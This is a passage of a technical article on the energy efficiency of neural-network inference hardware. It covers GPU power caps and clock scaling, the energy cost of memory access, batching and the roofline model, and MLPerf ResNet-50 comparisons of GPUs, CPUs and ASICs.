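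Over most of this range, then, running faster made NorthPole more efficient. Between 25 and 65.9 watts, its throughput-efficiency product on ResNet-50 rose fivefold.

Large GPUs tend to operate on the other side of the curve. In *Sustainable Image Inference in Practice* (2025), the Swedish IT company Aixia and the regional health authority Region Halland capped the power of several GPUs running ResNet-50 with 16-bit arithmetic. Under a power cap, a GPU lowers its clock and voltage until it stays within the limit. The power figures cover only the GPU.

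| GPU | Power, uncapped → capped (W) | Change in throughput | Images per joule, uncapped → capped | Change in images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 579 → 298 | −22% | 45 → 68 | +51% |
| B200 | 707 → 485 | −12% | 47 → 60 | +28% |
| RTX 3060 | 169 → 100 | −16% | 20 → 28 | +43% |
| RTX A10 | 88 → 76 | −19% | 21 → 20 | −6% |

The cube rule fits three of these four GPUs surprisingly well. Power fell with about the cube of throughput on the B200 and the RTX 3060, and with an exponent of 2.7 on the H100. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because two effects should push the exponent in opposite directions. Fixed power should make total power fall less steeply than the cube, while time spent waiting for memory should make throughput fall less than the clock speed. The RTX A10 lost efficiency because its throughput fell proportionally more than its power, which suggests that its default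 setting was already near the optimum.

Capping an H100 rarely pays if its owner needs the full throughput. Making up for the lost 22% takes 28% more GPUs, which would cost about 99,000 kronor for each original H100 at the white paper's approximate price of 350,000. If the GPUs ran all year, the cap would save about 1,700 kilowatt-hours per original H100. That is worth less than 700 kronor at the electricity price implied by the white paper's figures, not counting cooling. A cap makes more sense for a GPU with capacity to spare, or in a building that can't get more power. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), the automatic controls on GPUs set the highest clock that power and temperature allow.

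Setting the clock directly can save more energy than capping power. A cap has no effect on a GPU that is already drawing less than the limit, and many of the simulations that Afzal and colleagues ran on the H100 and H200 never reached the limit. The stress test did reach it, but the H200 still performed about 100 billion operations per second per watt with a fixed clock, compared with about 80 billion with a cap.

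### When memory limits the speed

The calculations above assume that throughput rises in proportion to clock speed, which is true while arithmetic is the bottleneck. In *Optimization of Layer Skipping and Frequency Scaling for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), halving a small GPU's clock from 612 to 306 MHz roughly doubled the time ResNet-152 took to process an image, from 13 to 26.5 milliseconds.

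When the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, lowering its clock speed reduces performance only slightly. *Pagoda* (2025) tested a ResNet on another small GPU, lowering the processor's clock speed without changing the memory's speed.

| Clock (GHz) | Time, relative to 1.3 GHz | Energy, relative to 1.3 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1.8% | −4% |
| 0.7 | +7% | −10% |
| 0.3 | +24% | −5% |

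Cutting the clock by more than three quarters made the network only 24% slower, because memory was the bottleneck for many of its layers. Of the four clock speeds, 0.7 GHz still used the least energy, with energy rising at both faster and slower clocks. *SparseDVFS* (2026) also reports that ResNet-18's speed levelled off at high GPU clocks while power kept climbing.

The clock speed that uses the least energy can differ between the stages of running a language model on the same chip. Liu and colleagues ran a model with 14 billion weights on Nvidia's A100 at clocks from 210 to 1,410 MHz. Reading a prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, took the least energy at 950 to 1,050 MHz. Generating the answer took the least energy at a lower clock, because that work consists largely of reading stored data. On recorded chat traffic, which left the GPUs lightly loaded, limiting the clock to about 750 MHz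 used 47% less energy than the default setting. Afzal and colleagues found an optimum of 990 MHz for a molecular simulation on the A100, so the range found for reading prompts isn't peculiar to language models.

### The energy of moving data

Clock speed and voltage determine the energy of each switch, but the number of switches and the length of the wires depend on the chip's design and the program. In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published a table of energy per operation that chip designers still use. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares his table with figures Google published in 2021 for a newer manufacturing generation.

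| Operation | 45 nm, 2014 (pJ) | 7 nm, 2021 (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 |
| 64-bit read from graphics memory (GDDR6) | – | 350–480 |
| 64-bit read from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | – | 250–450 |

Arithmetic became about three times as efficient, while ordinary DRAM improved little if at all. HBM, memory chips stacked and placed beside the processor, is several times as efficient as ordinary DRAM. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, summarises Google's comparison as a 6.3-fold improvement for DRAM and only 1.3- to 2.4-fold for SRAM, the memory inside the processor. The DRAM gain comes from packaging, so a chip that uses ordinary DRAM gets little of it.

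Memory uses so much energy because data has to travel along wires, and a longer wire has more capacitance to charge. According to Dally, moving a bit across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). An addition takes about 1 femtojoule per bit, the same as moving the bit a hundredth of a millimetre.

Larger memories have longer wires, and the energy of an access grows roughly with the square root of the memory's size, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016). Recent figures in *LLMET* (2026) fit this rule. For the 3 nm generation, access energy rises from 0.92 pJ per bit for 128 megabytes of SRAM to 2.42 pJ per bit for a gigabyte. That is 2.6 times the energy for eight times the size, close to the square root of eight, which is 2.8.

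A 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 pJ, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. *LLMET* gives read energies of 0.495 pJ per bit for a 40-megabyte SRAM at 7 nm and up to 6.6 pJ per bit for off-chip DRAM. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 8 pJ from the SRAM, roughly 50 times as much as the operation, and up to about 106 pJ from DRAM, roughly 700 times as much.

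A chip can afford such reads only if it uses each number many times. Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, express this as:

energy per operation = (energy per memory access ÷ operations per access) + energy of the arithmetic

AlexNet performs about 24 operations per weight for each image, counting multiplications and additions separately, and ResNet-50 performs about 306. If a chip reads each 16-bit weight from DRAM once per image and keeps everything else on the chip, the reads add 4.5 pJ per operation in AlexNet and 0.35 pJ in ResNet-50. The arithmetic takes 0.15 pJ per operation, so the reads would use 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic in AlexNet and more than twice as much in ResNet-50. Using each weight for several images per read lowers this ratio of read energy to arithmetic energy further.

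At 0.67 volts, NVIDIA's 5 nm test chip classified 4,714 images per joule with ResNet-50, or 0.21 millijoules per image. Its 141 kilobytes of SRAM hold only about 1% of the network's weights, even at 4 bits each. Reading all the weights from DRAM once per image would take about 0.67 millijoules at 6.6 pJ per bit. That is three times the energy reported for the whole image, so the reported figure can't include those reads.

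Lowering the processor's clock speed and voltage does not reduce the energy of a DRAM access. If DRAM adds a constant amount of energy to every operation, the most efficient clock speed stays the same, but choosing it saves a smaller share of the total energy. Pedram and colleagues point out that adding SRAM reduces the number of DRAM accesses but increases leakage. By the formula for the U-shaped curve, the extra fixed power from leakage also raises the most efficient clock speed.

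### Instruction overhead and precision

A CPU spends most of its energy on fetching, decoding and scheduling instructions and moving their data. Dally compares 250 pJ for an instruction on the ARM Cortex-A15, a CPU core that reorders its instructions to run faster, with 0.032 pJ for a 16-bit addition, so this overhead takes more than 99.9% of the energy. Simpler cores have less overhead. In course slides, DeHon (2017) lists 50 to 80 pJ for a simple integer instruction on the smaller Cortex-A7 and 200 to 450 pJ on the A15. The A15 runs ordinary programs faster but uses several times as much energy per instruction, even before any change in voltage.

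The remedy is to do more arithmetic per instruction. Using energy figures for the 45 nm generation, Dally estimates the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 pJ. That is 20 times the 1.5 pJ used by a single 16-bit multiply-add, but about a quarter of the 110 pJ that a matrix instruction uses for its arithmetic. Google's TPU takes the same idea further with its systolic array. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that the array uses each number it fetches more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

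Lower precision saves energy on both arithmetic and data movement. Halving the number of bits halves the energy needed to move a number. It cuts the energy needed to multiply to about a quarter, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. On NVIDIA's 5 nm chip at 0.46 volts, efficiency rose by a factor of 2.3, from 39.1 TOPS/W with 8-bit integers to 91.1 TOPS/W with 4-bit integers. This gain is between the twofold saving on movement and the fourfold saving on multiplication.

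Using fewer bits reduces accuracy. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, an image classifier called DeiT-Small lost 29 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. NVIDIA's researchers cut the loss to 3.6 points by giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, while the loss at 8 bits was 0.7 points. The 4-bit version classified about 3,500 images per joule and the 8-bit version about 1,500. Another classifier, ResNet-50, lost only 0.15% at 4 bits after further training. Using 4 bits instead of 8 also doubled the chip's peak throughput at 1.05 volts, from 1.8 to 3.6 trillion operations per second, without a faster clock.

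## How does processing images in batches change speed and energy?

Processing images in batches lets most chips handle more images per second and use less energy per image. A chip that processes 128 images together can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. It also has enough independent calculations to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batching also increases latency, because each image has to wait for the batch to fill and then for the whole batch to finish.

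### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Together with memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can transfer per second, it sets an upper limit on speed:

maximum speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this limit the roofline because it slopes upward and then goes flat on a graph of speed against intensity. The corner is at peak speed divided by bandwidth. *Pagoda* measured a peak speed of 14.7 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 164.4 gigabytes per second on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a small GPU module, with numbers stored in 32 bits. That puts the corner at 89.4 operations per byte. Below that intensity, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

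When the chip processes one image at a time, AlexNet's three fully connected layers perform far fewer operations per byte than at the roofline's corner, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. These layers hold 58.6 million of the network's 61 million weights, and each image uses each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. With 32-bit numbers, the chip reads 4 bytes for every 2 operations. In a batch, it reads the weights once for all the images, and each extra image adds only about 0.1 megabytes of activations.

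| AlexNet's fully connected layers | 1 image | 128 images |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 117 million | 15.0 billion |
| Memory traffic | 235 MB | 248 MB |
| Operations per byte | 0.5 | 60 |
| Maximum speed on the Orin (operations/s) | 82 billion | 9.9 trillion |
| Share of peak speed | 0.6% | 68% |
| Minimum time | 1.43 ms | 1.51 ms |

At the roofline, a batch of 128 images takes only 6% longer than a single image. Real programs are slower than this, but the comparison shows that extra images add little time when memory is the bottleneck.

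Newer chips need larger batches to reach the corner, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. *Pagoda* puts the corner at 27 operations per byte for the older Tegra X1. AlexNet's fully connected layers would reach it with a batch of about 55 images, compared with about 195 on the Orin.

Convolutional layers gain much less from batching because a single image already uses each weight at many positions. In ResNet-50, weights make up only 24% of the memory traffic for one image. Most of the rest is activations, which grow with the batch. ResNet-50's intensity rises from 19.3 operations per byte for one image to 25.3 for a batch of 64, and an infinitely large batch would raise it only to about 25.4.

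The energy savings differ in the same way. *Pagoda* estimates that the Orin uses 3.86 pJ per operation and 141 pJ per byte moved, in addition to its fixed power. By those figures, AlexNet's fully connected layers use about 287 pJ per operation with one image and 6 pJ with 128. ResNet-50 drops from 11.2 pJ with one image to 9.4 pJ with 64, a saving of only 15%. Measured savings for convolutional networks are often much larger, so reusing weights can't be the only reason batching helps.

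### Keeping the whole chip busy

Processing a single image can leave much of a large GPU idle. The Titan X has 24 multiprocessors, each of which runs blocks of threads. According to NVIDIA, an older version of its software split AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer into only two blocks for one image, leaving 22 of the 24 multiprocessors idle. For one image, the layer's output is a matrix with 169 rows, one for each position in a 13 × 13 grid. A batch of 128 images has 128 times as many rows, which is enough to occupy every multiprocessor.

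NVIDIA's next version divided the work more finely. The company used it in its 2015 tests, so the single-image results already include the improvement.

Each program a GPU starts also adds a fixed delay, which matters most for small networks. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) puts this delay at about 10 microseconds per launch on a small Jetson board. The board was running a speech-recognition network too small to fill its GPU, and batching cut the energy per sample by a factor of up to 20.

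*Pagoda* reports that increasing the batch size from one image to 64 raised the efficiency of YOLOv8n, a small network that locates objects, by 55%, from 19.1 to 29.7 billion operations per joule. Weights account for only 2.3% of the network's memory traffic, so its arithmetic intensity hardly changes with batch size, and nearly all of the gain comes from keeping the chip busier.

### NVIDIA's batched tests

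The 2015 tests are a fairly controlled comparison, because NVIDIA changed the batch size while keeping each chip, network and precision the same. The GPUs ran AlexNet on single images and on batches of 128. The CPUs ran CaffeNet on single images and on batches of 48, the largest that Intel's software supported. The table uses Yi and colleagues' method of counting bits per image.

| Chip | Images/s, single → batched | Power (W) | Energy per bit (nJ) | Time per batch (ms) |
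|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X | 405 → 3,216 | 164 → 227 | 257 → 45 | 2.5 → 40 |
| Tegra X1, 16-bit | 67 → 258 | 5.1 → 5.7 | 48 → 14 | 15 → 496 |
| Core i7 6700K | 62 → 242 | 49.7 → 62.5 | 510 → 164 | 16 → 198 |
| Xeon E5-2698 v3 | 76 → 476 | 111.7 → 149 | 934 → 199 | 13 → 101 |

Batching improved both speed and efficiency on all four chips, whereas along the 2018 boundary, faster chips are less efficient. The Titan X became 7.9 times faster while drawing 38% more power, so its energy per bit fell by a factor of 5.7.

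Batching cut the Titan X's time per image from 2.47 to 0.31 milliseconds. Perhaps a third of that speedup comes from reading weights less often. The chip's memory can deliver at most about 336 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights of the fully connected layers takes at least 0.7 milliseconds, and without batching the chip has to read them again for every image. Much of the rest probably comes from keeping the multiprocessors busier. The Titan X's 12 gigabytes of memory also let it use a more efficient convolution method that needs a lot of space, so the chip may not have performed exactly the same arithmetic in both tests.

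The results for GoogLeNet, which has few weights in fully connected layers, support this explanation. On the Tegra X1, with 256 arithmetic cores, batches of 64 made GoogLeNet only 1.6 times faster at 32 bits. On the Titan X, with 3,072 cores, batches of 128 made it 6.3 times faster, because the larger chip had far more idle hardware to use.

Canziani and colleagues found that AlexNet's time per image on the Jetson TX1 board, which uses the Tegra X1, fell roughly threefold between batches of 1 and 64, and they attribute this to the fully connected layers. The result is similar to NVIDIA's 32-bit speedup of 3.3 on the same chip. Canziani and colleagues also found that power was mostly independent of batch size, so the board saved energy mainly by finishing each image sooner.

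A small CPU gains less from batching a convolutional network. In *GDEV-AI*, Palaniappan (2026) ran ResNet-50 on a four-core Intel Xeon from 2013. One image took about 210 milliseconds and a batch of 16 took about 2,300, so throughput rose by less than half while latency rose elevenfold.

### Batch size on recent GPUs

On current GPUs, increasing the batch size to a few dozen images brings most of the efficiency gain. In *CARB*, Nguyen and Pan (2026) tested thousands of ResNet variants on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at a fixed clock speed. Average energy per operation was 5.9 times lower with batches of 17 to 64 images than with batches of 1 to 4. With batches of 65 to 256, it was 13% higher than with batches of 17 to 64.

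Latency grew much more slowly than batch size. As batches went from 1 to 256 images, the median time per batch rose about fivefold for one family of networks and fourfold for the other. These figures probably overstate the benefit of large batches. The images were at most 128 × 128 pixels, so processing one at a time left much of the GPU idle. Nguyen and Pan also had to skip combinations that exceeded the GPU's memory, which removed some of the largest networks from the large-batch results.

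Two other tests showed smaller gains. In *EdgeServing*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three ResNets on an RTX 3080. A batch of 10 images took two to three times as long as a single image, so throughput was 3.3 to 5 times as high. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* list MLPerf results for ResNet-50 on the Jetson AGX Orin. The Orin classified 1,538 images per second when they came one at a time (0.64 milliseconds each), 3,686 per second in groups of eight (2.18 milliseconds per group), and about 6,400 per second when all the images were available in advance.

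*Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024) explains why a GPU can draw more power and still use less energy per image. With a small batch, the GPU runs well below its power limit but takes so long per image that it uses more energy on each than it would with a larger batch. Once the GPU reaches its power limit, it can only process more images per second by using less energy on each.

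Their detailed measurements are for EfficientViT, which isn't a pure convolutional network. As batch size grew, its energy per image fell steeply and then levelled off, and its throughput plateaued. Beyond that point, larger batches mainly added latency. Yang and colleagues note that very large batches can increase energy use, because the software may switch to less efficient methods that need less memory. That might explain the slight rise in Nguyen and Pan's results. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that batching also cuts language models' energy per token by a factor of three to five.

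### Which uses can wait

If images arrive at a steady rate, the first one in a batch waits longest:

longest latency = (batch size − 1) ÷ arrival rate + processing time of the batch

A busy photo service can easily accept this delay. Suppose 3,000 photos per second reach a Titan X running AlexNet in batches of 128. The first photo waits 42 milliseconds for the batch to fill and another 40 for the result. A user would hardly notice the total of 82 milliseconds. At 100 photos per second, filling the batch alone would take 1.3 seconds.

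A time limit helps when traffic varies. In a technical overview of its inference platform, NVIDIA describes "auto-batching", in which the system collects images for a set time, such as 10 milliseconds, and then processes whatever has arrived. A 10-millisecond limit would gather about 30 photos at the higher rate and one or two at the lower. When traffic is light, the service keeps latency low but loses most of the energy saving. Latency hardly matters for stored photos that a data centre processes overnight, so batches can be as large as memory allows.

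Driving allows much less delay. A car travelling at 30 metres per second might have eight cameras, each taking 30 frames per second. A batch of 128 needs 16 frames from each camera, so the first frames wait about half a second, and the car travels about 15 metres before the computation begins.

The car can still use a small batch of one frame from each of its eight cameras. Those frames arrive together, so none has to wait for later ones. At the Orin's speed on ResNet-50, the batch takes 2.18 milliseconds, during which the car moves about 7 centimetres. Processing the frames one after another would take about 5 milliseconds.

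Vendors choose batch sizes with these uses in mind. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results for the B200, a data-centre GPU, at very different batch sizes. Part of BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar data for driving, processes a single input in 0.38 milliseconds. ViT Base, an image classifier, processes a batch of 2,048 in 219 milliseconds. Efficiency measured on large batches is a poor guide to efficiency in uses that process one input at a time.

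To meet a deadline, a system can also do less computation per image. Cao and colleagues' scheduler batches as many waiting images as it can, up to a maximum, and may stop the network at an earlier layer if the full computation would miss the deadline. Stopping early can greatly reduce accuracy. Their ResNet-50 classified 74.4% of images correctly with all its layers, but only 30.8% when it stopped at the last early exit.

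### Chips that hold all their weights

A chip that stores a network's weights in its own memory depends less on large batches, because it avoids the delay and energy of fetching the weights from DRAM for each image. Memory spread among the cores can also supply many weights at once, so the arithmetic units don't have to wait for weights even when the chip processes a single image.

Such a chip still needs enough parallel work. One solution is to give each layer its own group of cores, so that one image can be in the fifth layer while the next is in the fourth. Images can then enter one at a time without waiting for a batch. Not every ASIC has this advantage. Google's first TPU loads its weights from DRAM, so its fully connected layers still need large batches.

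In *Performance and Power*, John, Nassyr and colleagues (2024) tested Graphcore's GC200, which has 900 megabytes of memory distributed among 1,472 cores. They trained ResNet-50 on it with batches of 16 to 4,096 images. Throughput rose only from 1,828 to 1,892 images per second, and images per watt-hour rose by less than 2%. The GPUs in the same study generally ran faster with larger batches.

This is only indirect evidence about inference with single images. Training has to keep many activations in memory, and the GC200 could hold no more than 16 images at a time, so it processed larger batches in small groups. The flat results show that the chip was already close to its best speed with 16 images, but not how much speed it would lose with one.

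## How do GPUs, CPUs and ASICs compare on image classification now?

In a 2025 test with ResNet-50, NVIDIA's large B200 GPU classified about 33,000 images per second, 70 times as many as a small edge chip, and used slightly more energy per image. A server with inference ASICs used less energy per image than either, even counting the whole machine's power, but it used 8-bit arithmetic, while the GPUs used 16-bit. Recent results for server CPUs are scarce.

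### ResNet-50's place in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference is the main industry benchmark for comparing inference hardware. Companies run a set of trained networks on their own machines and submit the results for review to MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark. In the closed division, everyone must use the same network for a given task, which for image classification has been ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 images from ImageNet. Companies may lower the numerical precision, but the network must keep at least 99% of the 32-bit original's accuracy, which means classifying at least 75.7% of images correctly.

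MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists ResNet-50 in version 5.1 of the benchmark suite (September 2025), the last round confirmed to include it. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, which covers version 6.1 (September 2026), lists language, video, recommendation and speech models but no image classifier. MLCommons has probably retired ResNet-50, although NVIDIA's list isn't official.

Submitters had already been turning to other tests. AIwire (2025) reported that in version 5.0, a test using a language model with 70 billion weights overtook ResNet-50 as the one with the most submissions. The closest current test to a convolutional one is YOLO11, which replaced an older object detector in version 6.0. MLCommons (2026) chose a variant with 25.3 million weights, about as many as ResNet-50. But YOLO11 also has attention blocks and has to locate objects as well as name them, so its results in images per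 second aren't comparable with ResNet-50's.

The new test also lets submitters choose between two accuracy levels, 99% and 95% of the original's score. The 95% level allows much lower precision, so a comparison between two chips will have to use the same level for both.

### How MLPerf measures power

MLPerf measures the power of the whole machine at the wall socket. A second computer controls the meter and synchronises its clock with the machine under test. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage, so the meter can be set to the narrowest suitable range. The network then runs for at least 60 seconds, repeating its work if necessary, and MLPerf averages the power over that time.

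Tschand and colleagues measure energy only while the network runs, which excludes the energy used to prepare the images. A photo service also has to decode and resize each image, so its energy per image will be higher than the benchmark figure.

Many comparisons use rated power instead of measured power. The rating is usually the thermal design power, which is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. Tschand and colleagues warn that ratings often grossly overestimate actual use. The B200, for example, is rated at 1,000 watts but drew 707 in the test by Aixia and Region Halland. Using the rating would lower its calculated efficiency from 47 to 33 images per joule. A rating can also make a chip look more efficient than it is, because it covers only the card and leaves out the rest of the server.

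Few companies submit power measurements in recent MLPerf rounds because they are optional. Version 5.1 had only two power submissions, from Lenovo and GATEOverflow, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). For most new chips, MLPerf results therefore include speed but not energy efficiency.

### Results for ResNet-50

The table combines MLPerf results with the 2025 tests by Aixia and Region Halland, who ran ResNet-50 on twelve machines. They published efficiency as images per krona of electricity. At their price of 0.386 kronor per kilowatt-hour, a million images per krona equals 0.107 images per joule. Dividing images per second by images per joule gives the power in watts.

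In every row, energy per bit is based on the network's 224 × 224 input, which is 1.2 million bits. "Chip" means power measured at the accelerator alone, "wall" means power measured for the whole machine, and "rated" means the maker's figure. In MLPerf's offline mode, all the images are available at the start, so the machine can use any batch size. In single-stream mode, it receives each image only after finishing the previous one.

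| Chip | Test year | Process | Precision | Mode | Images/s | Power (W) | nJ/bit | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (GPU) | 2025 | 4 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 32,940 | 707, chip | 18 | 47 |
| H100 (GPU) | 2025 | 4 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 26,170 | 579, chip | 18 | 45 |
| A100 (GPU) | 2025 | 7 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 13,508 | 370, chip | 23 | 36 |
| L4 (GPU) | 2025 | 4 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 2,454 | 71, chip | 24 | 34 |
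| A10 (GPU) | 2025 | 8 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 1,888 | 88, chip | 39 | 21 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge GPU) | 2025 | 8 nm | 16-bit | Batched | 468 | 8.4, chip | 15 | 56 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge GPU) | 2022 | 8 nm | 8-bit | Offline | 6,139 | 60, rated | 8.1 | 102 |
| Hailo-8L (edge ASIC) | 2025 | – | – | – | 126 | 4.8, chip | 32 | 26 |
| Cloud AI 100 (ASIC), one card | 2022 | 7 nm | 8-bit | Offline | 23,808 | 75, rated | 2.6 | 317 |
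| Cloud AI 100, eight cards | 2022 | 7 nm | 8-bit | Offline | 116,636 | 693, wall | 4.9 | 168 |
| Cloud AI 100, eight cards | 2022 | 7 nm | 8-bit | Single-stream | – | 0.17 J per image, wall | 141 | 5.9 |
| Data-centre system, chip not named | 2024 | – | – | – | – | 8.7 mJ per image, wall | 7.2 | 115 |

The Cloud AI 100 is Qualcomm's inference ASIC for data centres. Gwennap's *Nvidia Orin Appears in MLPerf* gives the speeds for one card and for the 8-bit Orin. The figures for the eight-card server come from Qualcomm (2022) and appear to be for ResNet-50. Each card in the server processed about 14,600 images per second, well below the chip's maximum on that network, so the cards were probably running at a more energy-efficient setting. The last row is from Tschand and colleagues.

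The same ASIC appears much more efficient when its efficiency is calculated from rated power instead of measured power. One card processes 317 images per joule at its rated 75 watts, nearly twice as many as the eight-card server does when its power is measured at the wall. The host's power accounts for some of the gap, and different settings may account for some of it too.

The wall measurements are also better than the GPUs' chip-only figures, even though they include more components. This doesn't show that GPUs are inefficient, because the tests differ in two other ways. Aixia and Region Halland used only 16-bit arithmetic, although the newest GPUs also support 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In their fastest setup, the GPU also had to prepare the pictures, which MLPerf doesn't count.

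In these tests, efficiency rose much less than speed from one generation of large GPU to the next. The H100 was 94% faster than the A100 and 24% more efficient. The B200 was 26% faster than the H100 but only 3% more efficient. NVIDIA has since released the Vera Rubin NVL72, but its MLPerf results don't include image classification models.

### A faster data supply for the B200

In its first test, the B200 classified only 298 images per second, using 32-bit arithmetic and processing one image at a time. A laptop with an RTX 4070 classified 214. Switching the B200 to 16-bit arithmetic and to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for adapting a network to a particular GPU, made no significant difference. The server's CPU couldn't prepare and transfer images fast enough, so the GPU was busy only 5% of the time.

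Aixia and Region Halland then used DALI, an NVIDIA software library that prepares images on the GPU instead of the CPU. This kept the GPU busy more than 85% of the time, and throughput eventually reached 32,940 images per second. They credit DALI with a 50-fold gain. The full increase was 110-fold, and the rest presumably came from larger batches and running several streams of work in parallel.

A chip's benchmark speed is therefore an upper limit, and a real system may be a hundred times slower. Efficiency also falls, because an idle GPU still draws power. If the B200 had drawn just 100 watts during the first test, it would have classified 3 images per joule instead of 47. A GPU-only measurement also omits the energy used to prepare images when the CPU does that work, but includes it when DALI moves the work to the GPU.

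Some of the smaller GPUs may also have been short of data or poorly tuned. The RTX 3060, a gaming card, was 1.8 times as fast as the A10 and 1.3 times as fast as the more expensive RTX A6000, although all three ran in the same type of workstation. Aixia and Region Halland call this unexpected and suggest that optimisations they didn't try might have helped the slower cards.

The results differ even more for the Jetson AGX Orin, which classified 468 images per second in their test and 6,139 in MLPerf, 13 times as many on the same family of chip. Preprocessed images, 8-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA's own tuning probably explain most of MLPerf's higher figure. The chip drew only about 8 watts in the slower test, so its efficiency differed much less than its speed.

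### Results for one image at a time

The gap between large and small chips is narrower in single-stream tests, which process one picture at a time. In Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 MLPerf 2.1 Inference performance* (2022), a machine with five cards takes 0.40 milliseconds per picture, or about 2,500 pictures per second. Offline, it processes 118,819 per second, or 23,764 per card. A single picture can't easily be divided among cards, so the single-stream rate should be compared with the offline rate of one card, which is 9.5 times as high.

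The Orin gains less from batching than the Cloud AI 100 does. It processes 1,538 images per second in single-stream mode and roughly four times as many offline. One Cloud AI 100 card is therefore almost four times as fast as the Orin offline but only 1.6 times as fast in single-stream mode.

In single-stream mode, the Orin module uses less energy per picture than Qualcomm's eight-card server, although the server is more efficient offline. The server used 0.17 joules per picture in single-stream mode, 29 times as much as offline. If each picture took about 0.4 milliseconds, as in the five-card machine, the server was drawing roughly 425 watts while most of its cards were idle. The Orin module is rated at no more than 60 watts, so at 1,538 pictures per second it uses at most 0.039 joules per picture, less than a quarter of the server's figure. This gap reflects the choice of an eight-card server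 for one camera more than the efficiency of the ASIC itself. A fairer test of the chip would use one card in a small host.

Web services fall between the two extremes. MLPerf's server mode sends images at random intervals and limits latency. MLCommons' *Image Classification using ResNet50* puts server speed at around 80% of offline speed on most systems, though it can be below 50% on some. A machine with 18 Cloud AI 100 cards processed 351,057 images per second in server mode, 84% of the 418,794 it processed offline. A busy service can therefore keep most of the benefit of batching.

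### Server CPUs and the first TPU

Intel's recent server CPUs contain matrix units, which do more arithmetic per instruction and should reduce the overhead that made older CPUs inefficient. It is uncertain how far this has closed the gap with GPUs. Intel was the only maker of server processors to submit results for a CPU without an accelerator in MLPerf Inference version 6.0, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. Adding such a CPU to the table fairly would require a ResNet-50 result with measured power. In NVIDIA's older batched tests, the Titan X GPU processed 14 AlexNet images per joule and the Core i7 about 4, but neither chip had matrix units.

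A CPU can still be the sensible choice when there are few images to process. Aixia and Region Halland also tested software that analyses CT scans for changes in blood vessels and runs most of its steps on the CPU. Nearly every machine finished in three to four minutes, and the B200 took 2.3 minutes. On one laptop, using the GPU changed the time by only 0.4 minutes. Region Halland analyses few scans per day, so the white paper recommends an ordinary virtual machine without a GPU.

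Before GPUs had matrix units, an ASIC could be far faster and more efficient than a GPU or CPU. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues published the first results for Google's TPU, comparing it with the Haswell CPU and the K80 GPU on six neural networks, two of them convolutional. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two. Per watt of total server power, it delivered 17 to 34 times the CPU's performance and 14 to 16 times the GPU's.

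Some of that lead came from the test conditions. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU mostly used floating-point numbers. Google's services also had to respond quickly, which limited batch sizes on the CPU and GPU. GPUs have since added low-precision arithmetic and matrix units, so the 2017 ratios are not a reliable estimate for current chips.

### Efficiency over successive MLPerf rounds

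ResNet-50's energy efficiency improved in the early MLPerf rounds and then levelled off. Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 measurements from 60 systems over four versions of the benchmark. Among edge systems, ResNet-50 settled at about 1.5 times its original efficiency. They also found diminishing returns in data centres in the latest versions.

Software may account for a good part of the edge improvement. Tschand and colleagues followed one edge system whose hardware stayed the same for four versions. Its power draw fell with almost no loss of speed, and its efficiency on ResNet-50 rose by 28%.

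The plateau isn't good evidence that silicon has reached a limit. Efficiency on two newly added language models rose more than 100-fold in about a year, which Tschand and colleagues attribute to intense commercial interest. Engineers had already spent years optimising ResNet-50, and companies had less reason to keep working on it. New hardware could still bring large gains on another established test, the language model BERT. A newer version of one ASIC was about four times as efficient on it as its predecessor with the same software, although MLPerf hadn't verified that result.

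ResNet-50 results can also be a misleading guide to other workloads. A recommendation model in the same study performs only 6% more MACs per input than ResNet-50 but uses 2.3 times as much energy. Tschand and colleagues attribute the difference to moving data, since recommendation models depend heavily on memory. A chip that does well on image classification could therefore do much worse on such a model.

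### Microcontrollers and tiny ASICs

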